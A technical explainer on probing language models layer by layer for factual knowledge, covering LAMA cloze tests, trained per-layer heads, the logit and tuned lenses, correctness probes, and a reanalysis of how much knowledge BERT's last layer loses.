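# Measuring the factual knowledge a language model loses between its intermediate layers and its output

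## Facts, layers and probes

A language model computes each word of its answer in a series of steps called layers, and the output comes from the last one. Researchers can give the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Alabama is ___", and attach a small decoder to each layer to see how that layer ranks the candidate words. Often the right word ranks higher in later layers. But sometimes an intermediate layer ranks the right word first and the last layer does not, so the model gives a wrong answer.

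In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) counted the facts lost between the intermediate layers and the output of BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. They concluded that measuring only the last layer underestimates the model's factual knowledge. In 2026, researchers were still asking much the same question about far larger models.

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have learned the fact in training, or it may have learned the fact but failed to express it. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing facts call for a bigger model or more training data, while unexpressed facts call for better use of the knowledge the model already has. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) raises the safety concern that knowledge a model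 does not normally express could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

### How a transformer gets to a word

Nearly all of the models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector that a layer produces for one position is called a hidden state. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

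Inside a layer the update happens in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as two additions. An attention block gathers information from other positions in the text and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block then processes each position on its own and adds a second result. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ at some position, then

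$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the contribution of attention and $m^{(\ell)}$ that of the feed-forward block. One influential reading treats the feed-forward block as a memory: some of its weights detect a pattern in the incoming vector, and each detected pattern causes the block to add a particular stored vector. If that is right, a good part of a model's factual knowledge may sit there.

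After the last layer comes the output head, the part of the model that turns the last hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary. In its simplest form it is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(L)})$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $W$ has one row for each word in the vocabulary (about 30,000 in BERT's case). Multiplying by $W$ gives every word a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

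*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that the hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A word's final score is therefore roughly a running total. Suppose the right word leads its nearest rival by 2 points after layer 20 of 24, and the last four layers add 1 point to the right word and 4 to the rival. The rival then wins by 1 point, without any layer having to erase anything.

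(The bookkeeping is only clean in modern models, which rescale a vector before each block reads it. Early transformers, BERT among them, rescaled after each block, so their hidden states are not a plain sum.)

Reading a word directly from an intermediate hidden state is difficult because training fitted the output head only to the last layer. The output head can still be applied to intermediate hidden states, since they have the same length as the last one.

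### Models that fill gaps and models that continue text

BERT is a masked language model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by picking 15% of the tokens in a text at random, replacing most of them with a mask token, and having it predict the originals. They took the idea from the cloze task, a fill-in-the-gap exercise dating from 1953. BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it.

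Generative models, the kind behind today's chatbots, predict the next token from the ones before it. BERT can use the date to fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", but a generative model has to produce the city before it reaches the date. Testers must therefore word the question so that the answer comes last.

In a masked model, the relevant hidden state is at the mask token, while in a generative model it is at the last position before the answer, where the model predicts the first token of its reply.

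There is good reason not to assume that BERT's layers behave like those of a generative model, although the evidence does not directly concern facts at intermediate layers. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of masked and generative models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair had the same data and dimensions and differed only in attention pattern and training objective. A masked model of 400 million parameters beat a generative one of 1 billion on a standard test of inference between sentences, but generative models did better on generative tasks.

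BERT matters here because researchers developed the layer-by-layer measurement on it, though people mostly don't ask it factual questions. The field has largely moved to generative models, and *UltraBERT* (2026) notes that masked models have developed more slowly since BERT. Masked models remain common in search, and Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025.

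### Turning facts into questions

The usual unit for counting facts is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin). The relation type, here "capital", is the kind of link between the subject and the object, and one relation type covers many facts.

The standard way to test a language model on triples comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced a set of test questions called LAMA. For most relation types they wrote a single template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. Filling in the subject and blanking out the object gives a cloze question, such as "Dante was born in ___." The model ranks the words of a fixed vocabulary as candidates for the gap.

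The score is precision at rank 1 (P@1), the share of facts for which the correct word ranks first. Petroni and colleagues computed it for each relation type and then averaged over the types, so a type with few facts counts as much as one with many. Where several objects are correct (a country has diplomatic relations with many others), they removed the correct objects other than the one being tested from the ranking before scoring.

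They also restricted the test in ways that later work kept. Every answer had to be a single token, and the blank was always the object, never the subject or the relation. To compare models with different vocabularies, they limited each model's choices to the roughly 21,000 words that all the models shared.

The questions came from four places: Google-RE (birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia), T-REx (a wide range of Wikidata relations), ConceptNet (common sense, such as what ravens can do) and SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions reworded as sentences with gaps). These are the scores for BERT in percent, next to a baseline that ignores the subject and ranks words by how often they are the answer for that relation type in the test data:

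| Question set | Relation types | Facts | Frequency baseline | BERT-base, P@1 | BERT-large, P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 3 | 5,527 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 16 | 11,458 | 4.8 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | 305 | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

These were impressive scores in 2019 for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions. But on T-REx, the baseline of always guessing the most common objects gets 22%, only about ten points less than BERT-large. BERT-large's accuracy also varied widely between relations. It was 74.5% on those that pair one subject with one object, such as capitals, and 1.4% on birth dates.

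P@1 can underestimate or overestimate what a model knows. An answer in the wrong grammatical form scores 0. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, but the answer key had "dog". Near misses also score 0. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, but listed Rome ahead of Florence, the correct answer. Across T-REx, the correct word was among BERT's top ten about 60% of the time, roughly double the P@1.

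Petroni and colleagues found that rewording a template could raise or lower the score for the same relation type, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) makes the same point and reports that more varied prompts raised BERT's scores considerably.

The lower-bound argument seems sound as far as wording goes, but it doesn't account for lucky guesses, which raise the score. BERT tends to predict that a person with a French-sounding name is a French citizen, which is often correct and doesn't require knowing anything about the person. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without "understanding" the sentences.

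### Stored, readable, expressed

Petroni and colleagues used a simple working definition, in which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence expressing that fact. To test this, they passed the hidden state from the last layer to the output head and checked the top word. This was reasonable for comparing language models with databases, but it left open whether the last layer shows everything the model holds. Wallat and colleagues asked, "Is there more knowledge in BERT than what is reported?"

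Answering that takes a way to get words, or scores for words, out of the other layers. Any method that does so is a readout. Many readouts use a probe, a small model trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays frozen. (Confusingly, the LAMA papers also use "probe" for a set of test questions.)

It also takes some care with the word "know", which runs together three different claims about a fact.

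In one sense, a model knows a fact if the fact is stored in its weights. Researchers can't look this up directly, so they infer it. Calderon and colleagues infer it from the model's behaviour. They give the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, stopping just before the answer, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a direct question. If more than half of its gradable responses to either task are correct, they count the fact as encoded. They avoid using hidden states, partly because the leading companies do not release their models' weights and partly because it is still unclear how reliably such methods detect stored facts. Passing the test is decent evidence that the model has stored the fact, but failing is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a different context might have brought the fact out.

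A different claim is that the fact is readable at some layer, meaning that a particular readout gets the right answer from the hidden state there. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, use three readouts, apply each result only to the readout that produced it, and do not claim to find where a fact is stored. This caution is warranted, since a stored fact may be unreadable at layer 3 simply because the model has not retrieved it yet. A probe can also learn things during its own training, so a correct answer from a probe does not necessarily mean that the model supplied it.

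The remaining claim, that the model expresses the fact in its output, is not entirely easy to check. Gekhman and colleagues note that the answer can change with the phrasing of the question and the procedure for picking tokens, and that a model can produce a wrong answer while assigning a correct one a higher probability. LAMA answers are one token long, so a model that ranks the right token first has the right answer. Longer answers can start with the right token and still be wrong, and Ruscio and Thompson found that most full answers stayed wrong even after they had forced the right first token.

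In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (a separate paper with the same main title), Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, while random first tokens made results worse. So a sizeable share of wrong answers probably come from models that have the fact but fail to start the answer correctly. This is uncertain because the first token also gives away part of the answer, and Sok and colleagues accept that a correction alone does not prove that the model had stored the fact. The experiment also doesn't show whether any layer held a readable answer before the hint, since finding that out requires reading the layers.

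### Lost across layers or forgotten in training

A fact can go missing in two unrelated ways, and the BERTnesia papers use "forgotten" for both.

The loss in the opening example happens inside a single model with fixed weights, while it processes a single question. A fact is lost when an intermediate layer gives the correct answer and the last layer does not. The measurement concerns these lost facts, which Wallat and colleagues estimate are common enough in BERT to matter.

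The other kind involves a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task or new text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and facts can disappear in the process. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) studied this at length in the extended version of *BERTnesia*. A fact is forgotten if a probe could recover it from some layer before fine-tuning but can't recover it from any layer afterwards.

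The difference matters when someone tests a fine-tuned model only at its output. Suppose the original model got a fact right at its last layer, layer 12, and the fine-tuned model gets it right at layer 9 but not at layer 12. Someone who checks only the output would conclude that fine-tuning destroyed the fact, but checking every layer shows that the fact is still readable and now counts as lost.

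## Reading an answer from every layer

To find out whether a fact is readable at layer 9, a researcher has to turn that layer's hidden state into an answer. The model's output head does this for the last layer, but Wallat and colleagues considered BERT's head unsuitable for earlier layers because it was trained only on the last one.

Earlier vectors can differ from last-layer vectors in ways unrelated to facts. Suppose a model's late layers lower the scores of very common words by three points, whatever the question. The output head works well on vectors that include this correction. At layer 9, before the correction, the same head may rank "the" above "Berlin", even if it already ranks "Berlin" above every other city. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) suggests that networks may come to rely on the average contribution of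 their later layers in roughly this way.

They also found that the statistics of hidden states drift from layer to layer, so the head may read a feature from the wrong direction. In Pythia 12B, a generative model with 12 billion parameters, two dimensions with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the hidden states from there on. Without those two dimensions, the drift is smooth.

A misreading can make the count of lost facts too low or too high. If the head misses a correct answer at layer 9, a lost fact goes uncounted. If it is biased towards "London" at layer 9, it will appear to find every fact whose answer is London, and some of those will look lost by the last layer.

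### A trained head for each layer

Wallat and colleagues dealt with this by training a separate head for every layer of BERT-base. Each head answers the question "which word comes first here?", where "first" means top of the ranking for the gap. The procedure is:

1. Freeze BERT-base.
2. Give each layer its own copy of BERT's pretrained output head.
3. Run passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through the model with 15% of the tokens masked. Train each head to predict the masked tokens from its own layer's hidden states, and stop when the error on held-out text is at its lowest.
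4. Put a LAMA question through the model, take the hidden state at the mask token after each layer, and have that layer's head rank the vocabulary.

Leaving out constant offsets, the head for layer $\ell$ computes

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_\ell\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{GELU}(V_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}))\big)$$

$V_\ell$ turns the hidden state into a vector of 768 numbers. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. LN, or layer norm, rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. $W_\ell$ then scores the words, as $W$ does in the original head.

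Each head has about 24 million parameters, nearly all of them in $W_\ell$. Twelve heads come to about 288 million, more than twice as many as BERT-base itself, which is a lot of machinery for something that is only supposed to read. (Whether a head that size contributes knowledge of its own is a separate question, which needs control experiments.)

The more ordinary risk is a badly trained head. Belrose and colleagues, working with generative models, found that learning a new vocabulary matrix for a layer took many more training steps and larger batches than learning a small correction, and often gave worse predictions. Starting from the pretrained head should help, but Wallat and colleagues reported different results on how much. In 2020 they reported that heads starting from random values did as well as those starting from the pretrained head on early and middle layers, but worse on the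 last few. In 2021 they reported that heads starting from random values took longer to train but did not perform significantly differently at any layer.

The discrepancy matters because a poor head at layer 12, the last layer, misses correct answers, and each miss can then count as a lost fact. Starting from the pretrained head seems safer because it already fits that layer.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output head to every layer without any training, at the risk of misreading some layers. It dates from 2020, when an experiment on GPT-2 (an early generative model from OpenAI) showed the word ranking at successive layers converging more or less steadily on the final one. Like a trained head, the lens shows which word ranks first at a given layer.

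In most modern models the head applies layer norm before it scores the words. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, the final scores can be written in terms of any earlier layer:

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

The sum is everything the remaining layers will add. The logit lens sets it to zero:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

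In practice:

1. Run the model on a question and save the hidden state at the last position before the answer, after each layer.
2. Apply the model's final layer norm to each saved vector.
3. Multiply by $W$ and rank the words.

The logit lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer, so anyone with access to the weights can apply it in an afternoon, but its results can be unreliable. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues could get no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the word the model had most recently read.

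They also measured how far the lens favours some words over others in general. They averaged its probabilities over a large amount of text, did the same for the model's output, and computed the difference between the two averages in bits, where zero means identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

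Common software libraries return the last hidden state with layer norm already applied, so code that treats all layers alike mistakenly normalises it twice. Ruscio and Thompson made this mistake in an earlier version of their paper, and it distorted several numbers and one conclusion. Before the fix, the lens's top word at the last layer matched the model's real top word on 16% to 88% of test questions, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% afterwards.

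This error is especially harmful when counting lost facts, because it affects only the last layer and so makes correct final answers look like losses. Comparing the lens at the last layer with the model's actual output catches the error and takes only minutes.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues kept the model's output head and trained a small correction for each layer, which is applied before the head. Their method, the tuned lens, still shows which word ranks first at each layer.

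1. Freeze the model. Give each layer a square matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, with starting values that leave the hidden state unchanged.
2. Run ordinary text through the model and record, at every position, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and the model's final probabilities $p$.
3. Adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to $p$.
4. Apply the finished lens at the last position before the answer and rank the words.

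The lens computes

$$q^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

and training minimises the average, over all the text, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^{(\ell)}) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q^{(\ell)}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows when the lens gives little probability to a word that the model favours. If the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.8 and the lens gives it 0.1, that word alone contributes $0.8 \times \log_2 8 = 2.4$ bits. The vector $b_\ell$ can make up for whatever the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can undo the drift in coordinates.

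A correction for a model with BERT-base's dimensions would have about 590,000 parameters, a fortieth the size of a trained head. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. A set trained for one model works fairly well on fine-tuned versions of it.

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They erased directions that influenced the lens's output from the hidden states of Pythia 410M and measured how much the model's own output changed. Directions with a larger effect on the lens tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18. So the lens doesn't appear to rely on signals that the rest of the network leaves unused.

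Ruscio and Thompson use a simpler variant of the tuned lens. They fit a linear map that brings each layer's hidden state as close as possible to the last layer's, comparing vectors rather than probabilities. They fit it without using the correct answers, on 1,500 factual questions separate from the 500 they tested on.

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own final output, so there is much less risk of it learning the facts during training than with a probe trained on correct answers. But when the model's final answer is wrong, training pushes the lens at every layer towards the same wrong answer. If the late layers regularly replace small cities with capitals, for example, a lens at layer 9 can partly learn to make the same replacement, and the correct small city won't show up even if layer 9 favoured it. I therefore expect a tuned lens to miss some losses, though it should also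 produce fewer false ones than the logit lens.

### A correctness probe

The last method starts from a finished answer and tests whether it is right. It has become common for generative models. For instance, *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers on hidden states alongside scores from output probabilities to study OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public.

Gekhman and colleagues built theirs as follows:

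1. Pick questions that the model answers correctly when it always takes its most probable next token. Keep that answer as the correct example.
2. Sample 200 more answers to the same question at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. Have a separate language model grade them, and keep one wrong answer at random.
3. Run the frozen model on the question followed by each of the two answers, and save the hidden states.
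4. For every layer, fit a logistic regression that separates correct from wrong answers. Keep the layer that does best on a small development set.
5. To test a new question, score each candidate answer and rank them.

For a question $q$ and a proposed answer $a$, the score is

$$s(q,a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h^{(\ell)}(q,a) + c)}}$$

where $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state and $c$ is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1.

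The probe is tiny, with a few thousand weights. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and training on 1,000 worked almost as well. Most of the computation goes into the candidate answers. They sampled 1,000 answers for every test question, had them graded, and scored each distinct answer with several methods, which is why they used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

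A probe like this can easily learn something other than correctness. If the wrong examples are invented answers that the model would never give, the probe can score well by detecting how probable each answer is under the model. If the examples are the model's own right and wrong answers to many questions, the right ones mostly come from questions it can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe may then learn to recognise which questions the model can answer, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

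Taking both examples from a question the model can answer is meant to block both shortcuts. The reasoning is convincing, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether either shortcut would have caused problems in their data.

Selecting one layer by its development score also makes the method less suited to a layer-by-layer count, because it shows only that correctness is readable somewhere in the network. To show that a fact was readable at layer 20 and lost by layer 32, a researcher would have to report probe results for both layers.

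### Two readings of one question

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a generative model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for six candidate answers:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
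| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | near 0 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | no | near 0 | 0.002 |

The model gives BMW the highest output probability, about 63 times that of "Volvo." The probe ranks both correct answers at the top and BMW second from last. The useful information in this example is in the ranking, because every probe score is below 0.5 and a yes-or-no test with that usual cut-off would reject all six answers, including "Volvo Buses."

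The output column is measured at the end of the network, but a trained head or a lens can take the same kind of measurement at earlier layers. If a lens ranked the first token of "BMW" highest at every layer, the fact would not count as lost, but the correctness probe would still show that the hidden states distinguish the right company from the wrong one. A lens could also rank the right first token highest at layer 20 while a probe scores the full answer below a wrong one.

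Part of the explanation is probably that the methods read different hidden states. A lens reads the hidden state before the model has processed any answer, while a correctness probe reads it after the model has processed the question together with "Volvo Buses", and recognising an answer may be easier than producing one. A count of lost facts therefore shouldn't be added to a count made with a correctness probe.

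### Choosing a method and a position

For a masked model and one-token answers, the trained head at the mask position is the obvious choice. Both lenses are meant mainly for models that, unlike BERT, rescale a vector before each block. A researcher could still fit a tuned lens to BERT, and the lens's small size would be an advantage, but they would need to check its accuracy on BERT before relying on it.

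For a generative model, the tuned lens is the better default for finding which word ranks first. The logit lens takes little extra work and is worth running as well, because Ruscio and Thompson found that the facts flagged by different readouts only partly overlap. Both should be read at the last token of the prompt, provided that the answer begins immediately afterwards. Models without instruction training often start with a few words of narration instead.

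Ruscio and Thompson put three worked examples before every question to prevent this. They then checked that at least 70% of each model's fully correct answers began with the first token of an accepted answer, and the share was about 95% or higher for all 13 models. They also tokenized the prompt and answer together, because the same word can become different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it.

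Answers of several tokens are a problem for every method that ranks single words. In BERT the tester has to insert one mask per token, which gives away the length of the answer. In a generative model a lens can test the first token, but "New" is the start of New York and of New Delhi. At the output, the standard solution is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it:

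$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Longer answers tend to score lower because the product has more factors. Taking the $n$-th root corrects for length, but it can change the ranking. For the Volvo question, the plain product for "Volvo" is about twelve times that for "BMW Group". With the correction, "BMW Group" scores slightly higher, 0.114 to 0.110. A researcher could apply a lens at each answer position and combine the results in the same way, but from the second token on, the model has already been given part of the correct answer, so a high score there is weaker evidence of what it could have produced unaided.

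A correctness probe handles long answers more naturally because it scores the whole answer at once. It has to read the hidden state at or after the answer, because in a generative model the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same whichever candidate follows, so a probe there cannot distinguish between candidates.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compares token positions. The signal about correctness is already strong just after the prompt, probably because it reflects whether the model can answer the question. Within the response, it is strongest at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Volvo Buses" in a longer sentence. The last answer token worked better than the first, and the token right after the answer worked about as well as the last.

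*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes using GPT-4o to find the answer tokens in free text, with up to five attempts per example, and reports 96.6% accuracy. The analysis excluded examples where extraction failed, which could skew the sample towards answers that are easy to extract.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against fixing the token position in advance. It reports that probes confidently classified fragments such as "the city of" as true or false, although these make no claim yet, and it recommends letting the probe learn which tokens to use. The objection matters little when a short answer directly follows a question, because the tester knows where the answer is. It is more serious when a model answers in paragraphs, because the decisive words could be anywhere.

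## Counting the facts and relation types that the last layer loses

Wallat and colleagues ran the LAMA questions through BERT-base and used their trained heads to read an answer from each of its 12 layers. A fact counts as lost if the answer is right at any of layers 1 to 11 but wrong at layer 12.

Such rows are easy to count, but the published percentages are harder to interpret because researchers can combine the layers in different ways and divide the loss by different numbers.

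### The test questions

The count covers all four LAMA sets, about 52,000 facts in total:

| Test set | Relation types | Facts | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 41 | 34,017 | The capital of Germany is ___ | Berlin |
| ConceptNet | not grouped | 12,514 | Rocks are ___ | solid |
| Google-RE | 3 | 5,528 | Eyolf Kleven was born in ___ | Copenhagen |
| Squad | not grouped | 305 | Nathan Alterman was a ___ | poet |

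The sets are almost the same as those in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, except that the ConceptNet set has about a thousand more facts and Wallat and colleagues did not split it into relation types.

Petroni and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 Wikidata triples for each relation type in T-REx. Google-RE has 2,937 birthplaces, 1,825 birth dates and 766 places of death. They dropped two of its other relations because the answers were mostly longer than one token. For ConceptNet, they looked for an existing sentence that contained both the subject and the object, and blanked out the object.

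These differences affect how to interpret a loss. A question about the capital of Germany has one right answer, but a question about what rocks are like has several, including "solid" and "hard". When Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large "Birds have ___", it ranked "wings" and "nests" above the expected "feathers". If layer 10 ranks "feathers" first and the last layer ranks "wings" first, the fact counts as lost, although both answers are true. Some of the losses on ConceptNet are probably of this kind.

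T-REx may have a milder version of the same problem. About 13,000 of its facts belong to relation types where a subject can have several correct objects. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the expected answer is Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India first, which is also correct. Petroni and colleagues removed the other correct objects from the ranking before scoring. Wallat and colleagues do not mention this step and say only that they check whether the expected word is at rank $k$ or better. If they skipped it, a change from Uganda to India in the late layers would count as a loss.

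Later critics have found other weaknesses in LAMA. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point to evidence that models do well on it partly by making educated guesses. Their replacement, *KAMEL*, includes longer answers. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) adds that fill-in-the-blank questions can underestimate what generative models recall, though this matters little for BERT, which learned by filling in blanks.

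### Two ways of combining the layers

Suppose a test has ten facts and only the last three layers answer any of them:

| Layer | Facts answered correctly | P@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 50% |
| 11 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 50% |
| 12 (last) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |

The best-layer total is the highest P@1 that any single layer reaches. Here the last layer reaches it, with 6 out of 10, so the loss is zero.

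The pooled total is the share of facts that at least one layer answers correctly. Here it is 8 out of 10, because layer 11 adds fact 7 and layer 10 adds fact 8. The last layer loses both of them, so the loss is 2/8, or 25% of the pooled total.

In symbols, let $c_i^{(\ell)}$ be 1 if layer $\ell$ answers fact $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, with $N$ facts in the test. Then

$$\text{best-layer total} = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{(\ell)} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled total} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\ell}\; c_i^{(\ell)}$$

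The two totals differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the averaging. The pooled total is never smaller than the best-layer total, and subtracting the last layer's P@1 from the pooled total gives the exact share of test facts that are lost.

Wallat and colleagues print this formula for the total amount of knowledge in BERT:

$$\mathcal{P}@1 = \max(\{P^l@1 \mid \forall l \in L\})$$

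They define $P^l@1$ as the P@1 of layer $l$, so the formula, read literally, gives the best-layer total. But when they present the results, they say they compare the last layer with "all the correct predictions computed at any intermediate layer", which describes a pooled total.

Their results only make sense as totals pooled across layers. They report that average P@1 rises steadily with each layer, so the total for the best single layer would equal the last layer's score. The totals they report are 5 to 7 points higher.

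They could in principle have picked the best layer separately for each relation type and then averaged. That doesn't work for Squad, which has no relation types, and it is very unlikely for T-REx. Only three of the 41 types there are significantly better at an intermediate layer, and to raise the average over all 41 by 5 points, those three would have to gain about 68 points each. (Small gains on the other types could contribute a little.)

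The formula agrees with the text if it applies to each fact before the averaging. For a single fact, P@1 is either 0 or 1, so the maximum over the layers is 1 whenever any layer is right, and averaging these maxima gives the pooled total. Wallat and colleagues use the same idea in the 2021 version when they compare models before and after fine-tuning, where they count a fact as available if some layer can answer it. They released their code, so readers can check how it computes the total.

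The best-layer total shows whether someone could get more right answers by reading a different layer than the last, which they couldn't in the example. The pooled total shows whether the right answer can be read from at least one layer, but getting all of those right answers requires knowing which layer to trust on each question. For fact 7, layer 11 gives one answer and layers 10 and 12 give others, and a user without the answer key has no obvious reason to pick layer 11.

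Wallat and colleagues suggest that choosing layers well, or stopping the computation early, could make BERT more useful as a knowledge base. No method that picks one layer's top answer for each question can exceed the pooled total, and a realistic method would fall short of it, possibly by a lot.

### How much the last layer of BERT loses

These are the scores for pretrained BERT. The first two columns of numbers are in percent of the test facts, as Wallat and colleagues report them, and the rest follows by arithmetic:

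| Test set | Last layer, P@1 | Pooled total | Difference in points | Loss as a share of the pooled total | Loss relative to the last layer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 29 | 34 | 5 | 15% | 17% |
| Google-RE | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 50% |
| ConceptNet | 15 | 21 | 6 | 29% | 40% |
| Squad | 13 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 54% |

The scores are rounded to whole points, so the percentages in the last two columns could be off by several points.

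On every set, 5 to 7 of every 100 test facts are ones that some earlier layer gets right and the last layer gets wrong. As a share of the pooled total, the loss is much larger outside T-REx, mostly because BERT answers fewer of those questions correctly. For example, a five-point loss is a third of a 15-point total but about a seventh of a 34-point total.

This comes to very roughly 2,700 lost facts, about 1,700 of them in T-REx. The estimate treats an average over relation types as an average over facts, which shouldn't matter much because most types in T-REx have close to the maximum of 1,000 facts. The 35% figure for Squad is based on only about 21 lost facts out of 61, so sampling error alone could move it by about 12 points in either direction.

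Wallat and colleagues give the example "Rocky Balboa was born in ___." Layer 10 ranks the correct answer, Philadelphia, first, but the last layer ranks it 26th. The fact would count as lost even if the test accepted any answer in the top ten.

But a layer can give the right answer without representing anything about Rocky's birth. The Rocky films are set in Philadelphia, so merely linking "Rocky Balboa" with the city would be enough to pass the test. The answer was certainly readable at layer 10, but P@1 doesn't distinguish between losing knowledge of a birthplace and losing only a strong association.

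The last-layer scores are close to those that Petroni and colleagues published for BERT-base, which is reassuring about the retrained head at layer 12. But on T-REx the new score is 29 and theirs is 31.1, and a gap of about 2 points is not negligible when the loss is 5 points.

Several things could explain the gap. Wallat and colleagues used the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, while Petroni and colleagues used a case-sensitive one. Petroni's team also ranked only 21,000 candidate words, while Wallat's heads rank about 30,000, so a wrong word has more chances to come first. The retrained head could also contribute to the gap. If BERT's original head predicts some of the "lost" facts correctly, the model never lost them at its output. Running both heads on the last layer would show how many such facts there are.

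### What the published percentages count

Wallat and colleagues state in their abstract that intermediate layers contribute 17–60% of the total knowledge found. Elsewhere they give other figures, and not all of them follow from the scores:

| Published figure | What it is said to measure | What the scores give |
|---|---|---|
| 17–60% | Contribution of intermediate layers to the total knowledge found | 15–35% of the pooled total, or 17–54% relative to the last layer |
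| about 24% | Average knowledge stored in the intermediate layers | 28% of the pooled total, averaged over the four sets |
| 18% | Knowledge in T-REx that the last layer loses | 15% of the pooled total, or 17% relative to the last layer |
| about 33% | The same for the other three sets | 29–35% of the pooled total |
| 7% | Relation types in T-REx that an intermediate layer captures better | 3 of 41 |

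Much of the confusion seems to come from the choice of denominator. In the ten-fact example, the two lost facts are 25% of the 8 answered correctly at some layer, but 33% of the 6 answered correctly at the last layer. Either percentage is reasonable to report if the reader knows which denominator it uses.

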